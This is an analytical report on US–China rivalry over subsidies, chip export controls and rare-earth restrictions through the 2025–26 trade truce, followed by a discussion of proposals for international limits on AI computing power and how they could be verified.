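Aircraft are the classic case. European governments began supporting Airbus in 1970 to challenge the American manufacturers (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024, *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*). Both sides paid large subsidies and sued each other at the World Trade Organization, which authorised $7.5 billion a year in countermeasures in the Airbus case and $4 billion in the Boeing case. The two sides eventually agreed to scale back. This market was unusually close to the model because it had two companies and high barriers to entry.

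Evenett and colleagues also used data on thousands of products from 2021 to 2023 to calculate how often one major economy's subsidy was followed within a year by another's measure on the same product.

| First to subsidise | Responding side | New subsidy within a year | New import curb within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | EU | 93% | 68% |
| China | United States | 82% | 73% |
| EU | China | 66% | 17% |
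| EU | United States | 72% | 46% |
| United States | China | 55% | 25% |
| United States | EU | 74% | 61% |

The average for subsidies is 73.8%, but this does not by itself show that governments match each other's subsidies. Governments that subsidise often will overlap even if they ignore each other. A government that introduced subsidies for a product at random times, averaging 1.34 a year, would appear to respond within a year 73.8% of the time. The differences between pairs could also reflect how many subsidies each side grants.

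Longer-term data have the same problem. Martín Espejo found that between a third and two-thirds of subsidies in 2009–2016 came within a year of a foreign one for the same product. After 2020, the share was often above 60%. But the number of industrial measures also rose, from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to about 1,900. If measures were spread at random, that increase alone would raise a 50% share to about 70%.

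Governments may also be reacting to the same event rather than to each other. In *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) counted at least 305 measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in its first two months. The release of a popular chatbot could likewise lead several governments to fund AI at once. The counts are uncertain too, since Juhász, Lane and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods mixed industrial policy with other kinds of policy.

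Tariffs and other trade barriers are better evidence of retaliation, because governments can aim them at a particular country. In *The Architecture of Defensive Responses*, Martín Espejo (2025) found that after 44% of Chinese subsidies, the United States raised tariffs on the same product within two years. China did so after 42% of American subsidies but only 16% of European ones. The difference suggests that China was responding to its rivalry with the United States as well as to the subsidies, though the tariff war that began in 2018 would have produced some of these tariff increases anyway.

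In the most convincing study, *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked individual companies and found that larger subsidies to Chinese firms made foreign anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties both more likely and more severe. The duties offset about a quarter of the revenue growth that the subsidies would otherwise have produced, so a government that ignores this response will overestimate what its subsidies achieve.

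These studies mainly concern physical goods, so they are more relevant to chips than to AI models or cloud services. Even for chips, the order of events doesn't show who was responding to whom. American support for chip factories was partly a response to China's industrial plans, and China's Big Fund had already raised two rounds of money by 2019, three years before the CHIPS Act. The fund's third and largest round came two years after the act and after the first broad US export controls, so it could have been a response to either, or the next step in an existing Chinese plan.

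Export restrictions have become harder to reverse. Martín Espejo found that about half of those introduced before 2020 were still in force a year later, compared with more than 80% of those introduced in 2023 and 2024. Import barriers did not show the same increase in durability. Companies redesign their supply chains around an export control, and a government that has started to build its own chip industry has little reason to abandon it when the control ends.

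## Bargaining between Washington and Beijing over chips and minerals

The US government can withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the Chinese government can withhold refined rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and lasers. Since April 2025 each government has used what it controls to make the other loosen its restrictions. Their trade truce of late 2025 suspended some of these restrictions, and it now runs until 10 January 2027.

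### What each side can withhold

China had 91% of the world's rare-earth refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global figures cited in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Other countries mine the ore, but separating the metals takes hundreds of steps because they are chemically so similar. China's control is strongest over the heavier metals, such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

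AI chips contain very little of these metals, so a shortage would affect AI developers indirectly. Lithography machines use strong magnets to position silicon wafers, hard drives also contain magnets, and long-distance fibre-optic links use erbium to amplify signals.

A cut-off of rare earths disrupts manufacturing within weeks. China began to require export licences for seven of them on 4 April 2025. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had too few magnets. The metal costs almost nothing compared with the value of the production that stops without it. If a car's electric motor needs 50 grams of dysprosium at $300 a kilogram, the metal costs $15, but without it the manufacturer can't finish a $40,000 car.

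Cutting off chip sales works more slowly, because the buyer can keep using the chips it already owns. The damage appears months later, when a developer has to postpone its next model. Refusing to sell new chipmaking machines takes years to have its full effect, but refusing spare parts and maintenance would disrupt existing Chinese factories much sooner.

| | Advanced chips | Chipmaking machines | Refined rare earths |
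|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withhold them | United States | United States, Netherlands, Japan | China |
| When a cut-off hurts | After months | After years; sooner for spare parts | After weeks |
| Time needed to replace them | Years; Huawei's output is still very small | Probably longest for the most advanced lithography | Several years for heavy rare earths |
| Who loses sales at home | Nvidia and AMD | Toolmakers such as Applied Materials and ASML | Chinese refiners and magnet makers |

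Chinese experts accept that the machines are hard to replace. One told Tao that the most advanced lithography equipment remained a bottleneck even as new Chinese factories opened. Chinese rare earths are easier to replace, but not quickly. China cut shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan then financed the Australian producer Lynas. About a decade later, Japan still got around 60% of its rare earths from China, down from around 90%. Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium until May 2025, at its plant in Malaysia.

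China also loses less revenue from cutting off minerals than the United States does from cutting off chips. Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. The United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries in 2024. That figure excludes finished magnets, but China's magnet exports worldwide bring in only a few billion dollars a year.

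Cut-offs do the Chinese government more harm later, because each one gives other governments a reason to finance competitors. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, when the market price was about $60. If the market price stayed at $60 and MP sold its planned 6,000 tonnes a year, the guarantee would cost taxpayers about $300 million a year. The company's new magnet factory should start up in 2028, so American manufacturers will depend heavily on Chinese supplies for at least another year or two.

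### The rare-earth licences and the H20

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring exporters to apply for a licence for each sale of samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium, yttrium and some magnets made from them. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its slow H20 chip to China. American officials had considered restricting the H20 for months, so the timing doesn't show that this was retaliation for the mineral licences.

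The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut their tariffs for 90 days. Washington soon complained that China was approving rare-earth exports too slowly. At the end of May, the United States stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. Chinese chip designers can't easily replace this software. Negotiators met again in London in June. China promised to speed up its licences, and the United States lifted the software restriction in early July.

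In mid-July Nvidia said that the US government had promised to license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that this was part of the agreement on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip in the Geneva and London talks. The administration had justified the restriction on national-security grounds, so Beijing could conclude from these remarks that at least some security controls were negotiable.

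The H20 had little value as a concession. Lutnick said publicly that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s between August and October 2025.

### The ownership rule and the truce

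The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the US Entity List's restrictions on buyers to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Under this change, usually called the Affiliates Rule, listed owners' shares counted together, so it also covered a company with one listed owner at 30% and another at 20%. Previously, a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. The rule affected thousands of Chinese companies at once.

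Ten days later China announced its widest mineral controls so far, adding five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), some processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the controls also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States has long used for semiconductors. In many cases a product would have needed a Chinese licence if such materials made up 0.1% of its value. Exports for making the most advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses, would have faced individual review.

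A chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea might therefore have needed Beijing's permission to receive a machine built in the Netherlands. That gave China a claim over the AI supply chain similar to the American one, though Beijing would have had more trouble tracing small amounts of metal through foreign factories.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but the two sides settled before it took effect. Negotiators drew up the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed them in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soya beans annually. The United States lowered one of its tariffs from 20% to 10% and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported. Both governments suspended the port fees they had started charging on each other's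 ships.

The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks. China's rule on foreign products had not yet taken effect, since Beijing had planned to apply most of it from 1 December. Each government thus gave up mainly a new restriction and kept its older ones. The United States still barred sales of Nvidia's best chips, and China still required licences for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April.

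### The H200 and the summits of 2026

Less than six weeks after Busan, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. He said Xi had responded positively, but Trump named no Chinese concession in return. Reuters calls the result a licensing agreement negotiated by the two governments and reports that it followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters. That many chips would increase China's AI computing capacity by about a fifth, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of that capacity. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as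 sold, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their first summit, in Beijing, did not move the truce's expiry date of 10 November or end the licences on the seven rare earths. The second, in Washington in September, extended the truce by two months. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews.com staff, Bessent said the two sides had met to see whether they could make "a bigger deal", but he did not promise one by the new deadline.

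The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists the other results. The two governments agreed to set up a trade council and discuss lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side. China's list was mostly farm products such as corn, wheat, dairy and meat. China also agreed to import American coal in 2027 and 2028, equal to about 2% of its coal imports each year. Separately, the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of the trade results changed which advanced chips or rare earths either side could buy.

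Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China kept its October 2025 controls on hold until the same day. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), China also kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended, continued to charge a 10% tariff, and extended the suspension of measures against 11 American companies on one blacklist and 16 on another.

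### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

A week later BIS released its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule did not break any published promise, because the truce had given China nothing in writing on remote access, but it took away access that Tencent, Alibaba and others had been using openly.

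American politics had much to do with the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, efforts to protect the truce weakened enforcement of controls that were never formally part of it.

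China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule and that it disrupted normal trade and the global semiconductor supply chain. The ministry did not bring back the suspended mineral controls. Nvidia disclosed on the same day that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, so within two days Chinese developers faced losing both imported and rented chips.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met for 90 minutes in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration covered subjects such as nuclear risk and United Nations reform. It did not mention tariffs, rare earths or chips, EconoTimes reports. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the main tests ahead were the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changes in American politics.

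### Who wants chip sales, and who doesn't

Inside each country, some companies gain from chip sales and others lose. In the two-country model in the previous section, country A's AI developer gained 176 and its chipmaker lost 128 when A stopped selling chips to B. A government that bans or permits such sales therefore also chooses between two of its own industries.

Huang has been the most prominent advocate of chip sales to China. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market at home (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes the United States should not sell China powerful chips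 or the equipment to make them.

Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in what they recommend. Nvidia would gain billions of dollars in sales, while Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors. Chip buyers have another reason to support export limits when chips are scarce, because sales to China reduce the supply available to them. In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act's priority for American buyers.

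Nvidia's influence was strongest in 2025, when Washington reopened H20 sales in July and H200 sales in December. The Megaspeed scandal has weakened it. Huang used to say confidently that nobody was diverting his chips to China, but he gave the House committees no such assurance on 1 December, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). His case for licensed sales depends partly on the government being able to tell where the chips end up. In his prepared statement, he was more cautious and accepted that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). Nvidia has also set up a board committee on export controls and trade risk.

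Congress has become harder for the company to persuade. In the hearing that Hendrix transcribed, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The Republican congressman Michael McCaul expects both parties to support new chip legislation in the next Congress, Tao reports. A president has less to offer Beijing if the next Congress might block the chip sales he promises.

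China has a similar conflict. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent want Nvidia's chips, while Huawei and Cambricon benefit if those chips stay out. The Chinese government has mostly sided with its chipmakers, so Washington's offer of H200s was worth more to Chinese developers than to the Chinese officials negotiating. Those officials might value access to lithography machines far more, because the machines would help Chinese chipmakers instead of competing with them. But lithography machines are also what most American supporters of controls least want to sell.

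### Should governments trade security controls for commercial concessions?

American officials used to say that export controls protected national security and were not open to bargaining. The H20 decision ended that policy in practice, and people in both parties still argue about whether to restore it.

The first argument for trading is that China can stop American factories, including some that make weapons, within weeks by cutting off minerals, while the United States needs several years to build its own supply. Giving up a few controls may make the United States safer if it keeps the magnets coming until 2028. Some controls, such as a six-week-old ownership rule or a limit on a weak chip, might also be worth less to American security than a year of dysprosium. Finally, a government that refuses to discuss any of its controls gives the other side little reason to hold back its own.

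Opponents of such deals object that China can withdraw its concession more easily than the United States can. If Washington allows a shipment of H200s in exchange for a suspension of mineral controls, Beijing can end the suspension in a day, but the chips will keep running for about four years. Opponents also fear that concessions reward threats. China regained access to the H20 after restricting rare earths in April 2025, and in October it announced much wider restrictions. Finally, they worry that officials may avoid enforcing the remaining controls for fear of upsetting a deal, as Trump suggested Lutnick had done with Megaspeed.

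The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule ten days before China's October announcement, so Beijing could just as fairly say that Washington escalated first. The argument about reversibility is stronger, but it also applies to minerals, since manufacturers can stockpile rare earths during a truce and the magnets they build into cars and missiles stay there.

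The record of the main concessions gives some support to both sides.

| Concession | What it bought | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US lifts its limits on chip-design software, July 2025 | Faster Chinese licences for rare earths | About three months, until China's October announcement |
| US promises to license the H20, July 2025 | The same, according to Lutnick | About three months; few Chinese companies bought the chip |
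| US suspends the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | Suspension of China's October 2025 mineral controls | 14 months, if both sides keep to January's date |
| US allows H200 sales, December 2025 | No Chinese concession that Trump named; 25% of the sales | About four months of confirmed deliveries, July to November 2026 |
| China resumes large purchases of soya beans, late 2025 | Part of the tariff cuts and suspensions agreed in Busan | On schedule in September 2026, though other farm purchases fell short |

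The exchange in which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its October mineral controls has worked best. Both measures were new. Each government could restore its own quickly, and both suspensions end on the same day, so neither side has to trust the other very much. But the exchange only returned the two countries to roughly where they had been in early September 2025, so it is better evidence that they can stop an escalation than that they can solve the original dispute.

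The chip sales did much worse. The United States gave up part of its advantage in computing power, and Beijing showed little interest in offering concessions in return. Supporters of the H200 decision can reply that the American government collected a duty and that few of the chips reached mainland China, so the harm to security was also small. Even so, the outcome suggests that selling chips is a poor way to obtain minerals, at least while China is trying to build up Huawei.

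November's events suggest that the United States can also tighten some controls without losing the truce. China protested the remote-access rule but kept the mineral suspensions in place. It had reason to hold back, because the Shenzhen meeting was two days after its protest and the truce was due to expire in less than two months. It may also have been saving its response for January, so it is too early to conclude that the truce will survive the rule.

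### Suppliers in allied countries

Neither government controls the whole supply chain, and companies in four other places make much of what the United States threatens to withhold. The governments of those places do not take part in the talks, but they can weaken American pressure by refusing to join it, and China can punish them if they do.

The Netherlands matters because it controls ASML's exports. It has never allowed the company to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for the better models of the previous generation. ASML still made about 36% of its sales in China in 2024. American toolmakers complain when foreign rivals can sell equipment or services that they can't. Senate bills described by ABC News would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

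The dispute between the US and China also reached Nexperia, a maker of simple chips for cars with headquarters in the Netherlands. The Affiliates Rule would have restricted Nexperia because it belonged to a Chinese company on the US Entity List. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about its management. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began to allow exports again.

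Beijing now offers Europe a trade too. In October 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson said China would keep making rare-earth licences easier to get, and hoped Europe would help with licences to sell Chinese buyers goods that have both civilian and military uses, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Many chipmaking machines fall into that category, though the spokesperson did not mention ASML.

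Japan makes etching and coating equipment, as well as most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use. It has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Japan has long tried to buy fewer Chinese minerals, but this has not fully protected it from Chinese export restrictions. China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. Japan's imports of raw dysprosium fell 82% in the first half of the year, according to a Global Times headline. Japan therefore risks further restrictions if it tightens equipment controls at Washington's request.

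Since December 2024 American rules have restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. The restriction adds to Huawei's memory shortage. The two Korean companies also run large memory factories in China, which need American equipment. In August 2025 the US government cancelled the companies' open-ended permission to import that equipment, and later replaced the permission with yearly approvals. Washington can now press the companies each year when they need approval, and the Chinese government can press them through the same factories.

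China has shown that it will punish a Korean company over a dispute with the United States. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on five American-linked units of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. It suspended the sanctions under the truce, and in November it extended that suspension, along with the others, to January.

Taiwan supplies the most important product, the chips, including the H200s that Washington and Beijing were bargaining over. It has mostly supported the American restrictions, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of buyers that need an export permit. The American controls on finished chips would be much less effective if TSMC stopped following US rules, but TSMC would risk a great deal by doing so because it relies on American machines and customers.

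These dependencies help explain why the United States has bargained mainly with finished chips. A president can allow or block H200 sales within weeks by changing an American rule. A stricter ban on older lithography machines might hurt China more in the long run, but the president would first have to persuade or force the Dutch and Japanese governments to share the cost.

### What the two governments still have to settle

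The truce expires on 10 January 2027. If neither side acts before then, the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 mineral controls will come back into effect, and manufacturers around the world may need Chinese licences for products containing small amounts of rare earths. The governments could prevent this without a full agreement by extending the suspensions again, as they did in November.

The older restrictions have no expiry date. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, and the United States still bars its most advanced chips from China. Nvidia currently has no plans to ship more H200s. Tao reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that the government would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Hassett also said that sales of the next generation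 would face stricter procedures.

Tariffs could also upset the truce. The planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side still need domestic approval. American courts have struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency-powers law, and his administration has said it will replace them using Section 301, a statute on unfair trade practices. China's tariff commission warned in November that it would adjust its own tariffs in response, according to AsiaOne.

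A new US Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets a week before the truce expires. The comment period for the remote-access rule and the grace period for existing data centres both end in the weeks after the truce. BIS could still soften the rule in that time, which would give American negotiators something to offer, but they would have to explain the change to a Congress that wants stricter controls.

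## Negotiating limits on computing power between unequal countries

The United States and China have bargained over which chips China may buy, but neither has offered to limit the compute its own developers use. Some researchers want governments to agree on such limits, so that developers everywhere would build stronger models more slowly or under inspection. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they focus on compute because large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and regulators can write a limit as a number of operations.

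The United States has about six times as much computing power as China, so any limit must either preserve that lead or reduce it.

### Three ways to set a limit

American companies are spending almost six times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as Chinese companies. If this spending is a crude measure of computing power, the United States has almost six times as much as China.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
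|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's level | 6 | 1 | 6:1 | 5 |
| Equal growth, with both doubling | 12 | 2 | 6:1 | 10 |
| Equal ceiling at twice China's level | 2 | 2 | 1:1 | 0 |

China would reject a freeze because the agreement would hold it at a sixth of the American level for as long as it lasted. The US government might reject it too, since each side would compare a freeze with what it expected without one. Rhodium Group estimates that strict export controls would raise the American lead to 12:1 in 2027, while permissive controls and fast growth in Chinese chip output would reduce it to 3:1 by 2030. An American negotiator who expects 12:1 would see a freeze as a loss, and so would a Chinese negotiator who expects 3:1. No ratio could satisfy both unless they valued the added safety enough to accept a worse position.

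Letting both countries increase their computing power by the same factor would suit American companies best, but it would do little to slow AI down. How much the wider absolute gap matters depends on how the compute is used. Models tend to improve by a similar amount each time developers multiply training compute by the same factor, so a constant ratio might keep the best models about equally far apart. But if both countries doubled their compute, a lead of five units would become ten, and the leading country could use the larger surplus to run AI agents for research or cyber-defence. China would probably reject the rule for that reason. Being allowed to double would also do little for a country that can't make enough chips and needs US licences to import the best ones.

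The equal ceiling would let China double its computing power and make the United States cut its own by two-thirds, so Washington would refuse it. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, and the United States has six times as many, American companies would have to switch off about 11 million. At $30,000 each, those would be worth roughly $340 billion.

A compromise might let each country add the same amount of computing power. If both added one unit, the ratio would fall from 6:1 to 3.5:1 and the gap would stay at five units. The United States would keep its absolute lead and China would catch up in relative terms, but each would still have to give up something it wants.

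Countries have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain each. Japan agreed partly because it could not afford a building race, and partly because the other two promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. It still resented the ratio, and in 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

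### What spending does not measure

Capital expenditure is counted by the year, but a country's compute comes from chips bought over several years. If both countries held their annual spending constant, their compute would keep growing. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the same number of leading chips bought two years later would be about 2.6 times as fast.

The same spending also buys different amounts of compute in each country, because construction is cheaper in China but many developers there have to buy slower chips.

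Rented chips are another problem, because capital expenditure is attributed to the chips' owner, not the developer renting them. Suppose that Chinese developers add 60% to their compute by renting from American cloud companies, in line with the estimate of US cloud rentals made before the November rule. Counting compute by user would then change the ratio from 6:1 to 5.4:1.6, or about 3.4:1. A negotiator could therefore change the starting ratio substantially by choosing whether to count compute by owner or by user.

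Even a perfect measure of compute would not show how capable a model is, since Moonshot came close to matching GPT-5 with roughly a sixteenth of the training compute. Developers would keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute under a freeze, so a fixed limit would restrain them less each year.

### Trading chips for safety rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would attach conditions to chip sales instead of setting a ceiling. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't accept international safeguards. The agreement would work roughly as follows:

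1. A country requires its developers to report their largest training runs, assess the risks, protect the models from theft and allow independent tests.
2. It tracks the advanced chips on its territory.
3. An International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks that the country is following agreed standards.
4. Chip-producing countries sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that pass. A country that fails can try again once it has fixed the problem.

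Belfield would start with a registry of advanced chips, which could initially rely on reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, and would add audits and security features on the chips later. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to chips to be effective because they go out of date quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

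A country that followed the rules could buy as many chips as it could pay for, so negotiators would not have to agree on a ratio. Unlimited purchases should appeal to China, but the United States would hesitate to allow them because a well-regulated Chinese developer with unlimited Nvidia chips would still be a competitor and might serve the Chinese military.

One of three objections Belfield discusses is that restrictions encourage countries to smuggle chips, build their own or find methods that need less compute. Belfield replied in 2024 that smuggling was small in scale and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years away. The second claim has held up, but Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought in about a third of China's compute through 2025.

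Critics could also call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it would allow only some countries to have a powerful technology. Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent such limits. The penalty would also be uneven, because other members could deny chips to a Gulf state that broke the rules but would find it very hard to deny them to the United States, which designs most of them.

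Finally, China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield answers that the existing controls cut China off completely, while the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. Still, Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger over the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. An agreement among American allies could make their developers safer, but it would not limit China, their main rival.

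Events since 2024 have weakened the case further. The United States began to license H200 chips for China without asking for any safety rules, and Beijing then discouraged companies from bringing them into the mainland. If China's government puts its own chipmakers first, access to American chips is a smaller reward than Belfield assumed. The Emirates were more interested and accepted strict security conditions for their licences, but those conditions were meant mainly to stop chips from reaching China rather than to make models safer.

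### What inspectors could check in 2026

Any limit also needs inspectors who can tell whether a country is cheating. Ansari reviewed 20 possible methods and found that a treaty would depend most on the methods that are least developed. The table covers five monitoring methods.

| Method | What it could confirm in 2026 | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long | Use of private clusters, or a customer's total across several providers |
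| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job was AI training, with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests | Whether someone had disguised the job |
| Identity checks on customers | Who rented the chips from a given provider | Whether the customer had split the work among providers |
| Power readings and infrared images | That a large data centre was running | Whether it was training AI or simulating the climate |
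| Meters built into chips | Nothing yet, as no working prototype existed | The number of operations a chip had performed |

Even with 95% accuracy, the software would flag more harmless jobs than secret training runs when secret runs are rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are secret training runs, and the software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would catch nine or ten of the secret runs but also flag about 50 harmless jobs. Inspectors would need to look more closely at some 60 jobs, many of them commercial secrets. A government that wanted to cheat would also disguise its runs, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion.

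A limit on electricity would be easier to check than a limit on operations, but it would affect the two countries unequally. If Chinese chips use 40% more power for the same work, a Chinese data centre gets 29% less compute from the same grid connection. Each side could also raise its compute within the limit by installing more efficient chips.

Meters on the chips would measure compute most directly. One design would put 10,000 tiny security blocks on each processor, and each block would count down an allowance that only a valid licence could renew. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but an attacker could reach them because they would be spread across the chip. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect, but it might slow the AI chip down and would create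 a single point of failure. The counters that already track the H100's operations would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software.

By one estimate that Ansari cites, chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such meters, and enough metered chips would be in use four years after that. If work had started in April 2026, inspectors could have started relying on the meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may make many more of its own chips, and an agreement would need meters on those as well. Ansari argues that the meters don't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is also how nuclear inspections work.

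Inspectors would also need to know how much compute each country had at the start. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. The difference between those two figures is nearly half of ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's whole supply. A ceiling set at twice China's level would double any error in measuring that level. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include the smuggled chips, and Beijing would have little reason to give Washington evidence of the smuggling.

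### The talks of 2026

No government agreed to limit its compute in 2026, and most of the talks on AI safety didn't deal with chips at all.

| Initiative | Participants | Does it touch chips or compute? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November | Six countries and ten companies | No |
| UN request for a global framework, November | Secretary-General to all countries | Not specifically |
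| Employees' letter on pacing AI, July | More than 1,100 staff at AI companies | Perhaps indirectly |
| Dario Amodei's essays, September and November | Head of Anthropic | Yes, but the chip limits apply only to China |

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and a further exchange in November on the technology's "risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, whose passages on these points are almost identical and don't mention chips or compute.

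The officials who discussed AI were also negotiating tariffs, so they could have linked AI safety to chip sales. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled that out, calling advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and saying the negotiations didn't cover them (The Straits Times, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*, 2026).

Both sides then described a similar agenda for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to discuss how to test models before release and keep humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) listed shared definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a role for more countries in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they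 had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This promise does not require either country to give up computing power. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

France and Canada were among the six countries that signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China, which have most of the world's compute, did not sign.

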